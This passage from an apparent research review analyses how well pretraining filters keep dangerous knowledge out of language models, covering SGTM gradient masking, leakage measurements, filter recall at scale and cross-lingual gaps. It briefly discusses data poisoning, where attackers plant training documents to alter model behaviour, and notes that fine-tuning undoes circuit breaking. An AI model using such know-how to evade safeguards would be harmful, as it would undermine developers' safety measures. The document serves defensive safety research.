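Shilov and colleagues take it for granted that a filter will miss some text, and try to limit what the model does with it. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking or SGTM, reserves a small part of the model for unwanted knowledge. In training, the method handles three groups of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters.
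- For text that is clearly harmless, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Unwanted text that slipped into the uncertain group should then do little harm, because even without a label it mostly changes the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues think this happens because those parameters already handle such text. Measurements of how strongly each kind of text changed each part of the model support this explanation.

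They tested the method by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To measure how much got through, they define

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) ÷ (Spanish tokens without a label)

In one case, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, and the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was about 0.007. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

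The fall in leakage applies to SGTM, not to ordinary filters. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual, so a filter's leakage is 1 by definition at every model size. The models were also tiny, and the test measured a skill, predicting Spanish, rather than knowledge of facts. In a more realistic test, SGTM removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia more thoroughly than two filters did, but used about 5% more compute.

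It is an open question how SGTM would treat a missed copy in another language. If all the labelled examples are in English, a Korean page on the same subject will change the reserved parameters only if the model already processes the two languages alike. If it processes them separately, the model will probably store the page's facts in its other parameters, though those facts would then also be harder to use in English. SGTM might therefore work better across languages in models where facts transfer easily between them.

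### The argument from data poisoning

Shilov and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary filters from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. They cite Souly and others, who found that the number of planted documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. They infer from this that larger models need more accurate classifiers to stay equally safe.

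The inference depends on how much text the models read. If a training set contains *U* unwanted documents and the filter has recall *r*, it misses (1 − *r*)*U* of them. To keep this number below some harmful level *k*, the developer needs

*r* > 1 − *k*/*U*

If the training data contains 10,000 unwanted documents and 100 missed documents are enough to cause harm, the filter needs a recall of just over 99%. A model ten times larger is usually trained on about ten times as much text. If that text contains 100,000 unwanted documents, the filter needs a recall of over 99.9%. In this argument, the larger model is at greater risk because its training data contains more copies, not because it learns better from each one. A larger model trained on the same amount of text, with the same number of unwanted documents, would not need a better filter.

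The comparison with poisoning is also loose. An attacker writes documents to have as strong and consistent an effect as possible, usually on the model's behaviour, whereas a document that a filter misses may mention the fact only once, in passing. A model could need many more copies to learn a fact than to pick up a planted behaviour, and the number needed for a fact could change with model size even if the number needed for a behaviour doesn't.

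### Do filters work better or worse in larger models?

Rathi and Radford say that filtering becomes more effective with scale, while Shilov and colleagues say that larger models require better classifiers. Much of this disagreement arises because they measure different things. Rathi and Radford measure the slowdown of a filtered model relative to an unfiltered one of the same size, while Shilov and colleagues' poisoning argument concerns a fixed amount of harm. A larger filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still have learned more of the dangerous facts than a smaller filtered model.

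Rathi and Radford's larger models were trained on more text than the smaller ones. The same classifiers filtered it, so the larger models must also have seen more medical text that the filter had missed. If a constant number of missed documents were enough to restore an ability, the largest models should have begun to catch up with the unfiltered ones, but they fell further behind. This counts against the poisoning argument as it applies to broad knowledge of a subject in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

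A few missed documents can teach a model one dangerous method while barely changing how well it predicts medical text on average, so the average is weaker evidence about a single fact. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend they found could reverse in much larger models, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models were all the same size, also call for tests at different scales. No one has yet directly measured how much one missed copy adds to what a large model knows compared with a small one.

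### Is one copy enough?

For a single missed copy to do harm, four things have to happen. The chance that all of them do is

P(survives the filter) × P(learned, if it survives) × P(transfers, if learned) × P(elicited, if it transfers)

Researchers have measured something close to each of these, but in different models and with different facts:

| Link in the chain | A measured value | What the researchers tested |
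|---|---|---|
| A copy survives | 2% of unwanted documents | Keyword filter on English papers and rewrites of them |
| The model learns from it | Four copies raised accuracy by 5 points with 124 million parameters and by 20 with 1.6 billion | Exact copies of multiple-choice questions |
| The fact transfers | About one fact in six | English facts in Persian, 572 million parameters |
| A user can elicit it | 40–65% of stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly | Reasoning before answering, in a single language |

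These values give some idea of which links are weak, but multiplying them together would be wrong because each depends on conditions the others don't share.

Surviving the filter is the easiest step for well-known facts. If a fact has *n* copies and the filter catches each with probability *r* (its recall), independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *r*<sup>n</sup>. With 10,000 copies and a recall of 99%, at least one is practically certain to survive. With five English copies and a recall of 98%, the chance is under 10%, but adding a single Korean copy that the filter has only a 30% chance of catching raises it to 73%. Gaps in the filter's coverage therefore matter most for obscure facts, which are also the hardest for models to learn.

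The weakest part of the claim that one copy is enough seems to be its assumption that the model can learn a fact from a single reading. The small models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment needed more than ten copies to reproduce a solution, and almost nothing transferred in the Persian experiment for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. This kind of training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a finished model's handling of an unwanted subject, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. If those models had kept much hidden knowledge from documents the filter missed, some of it should have come back. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and answered questions in English, so the result doesn't show what a much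 larger model might retain from a missed page in Russian.

An example with invented numbers shows how model size could affect the whole chain. Suppose a missed Korean copy has a 70% chance of surviving, and a user who tries hard can elicit 90% of what transfers. If a small model has a 5% chance of learning the fact and a 15% chance of transferring it to English, the chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.9, or about 0.5%. If a larger model has a 20% chance of learning the fact and a 20% chance of transferring it, the chance of harm is about 2.5%. The fourfold rise in learning matches the table, and the rise of a third in transfer matches the difference in HAT score between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. On these assumptions, a missed copy matters about five times as much in the larger model, mostly because that model is more likely to learn the fact.

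A laboratory procedure involves many facts, and a model that knows only some of them may be of little use. If eight facts each had an independent 2.5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that all eight would get past it would be negligible. But the chances aren't independent when one document contains the whole procedure, because a filter that misses the document misses all eight facts.
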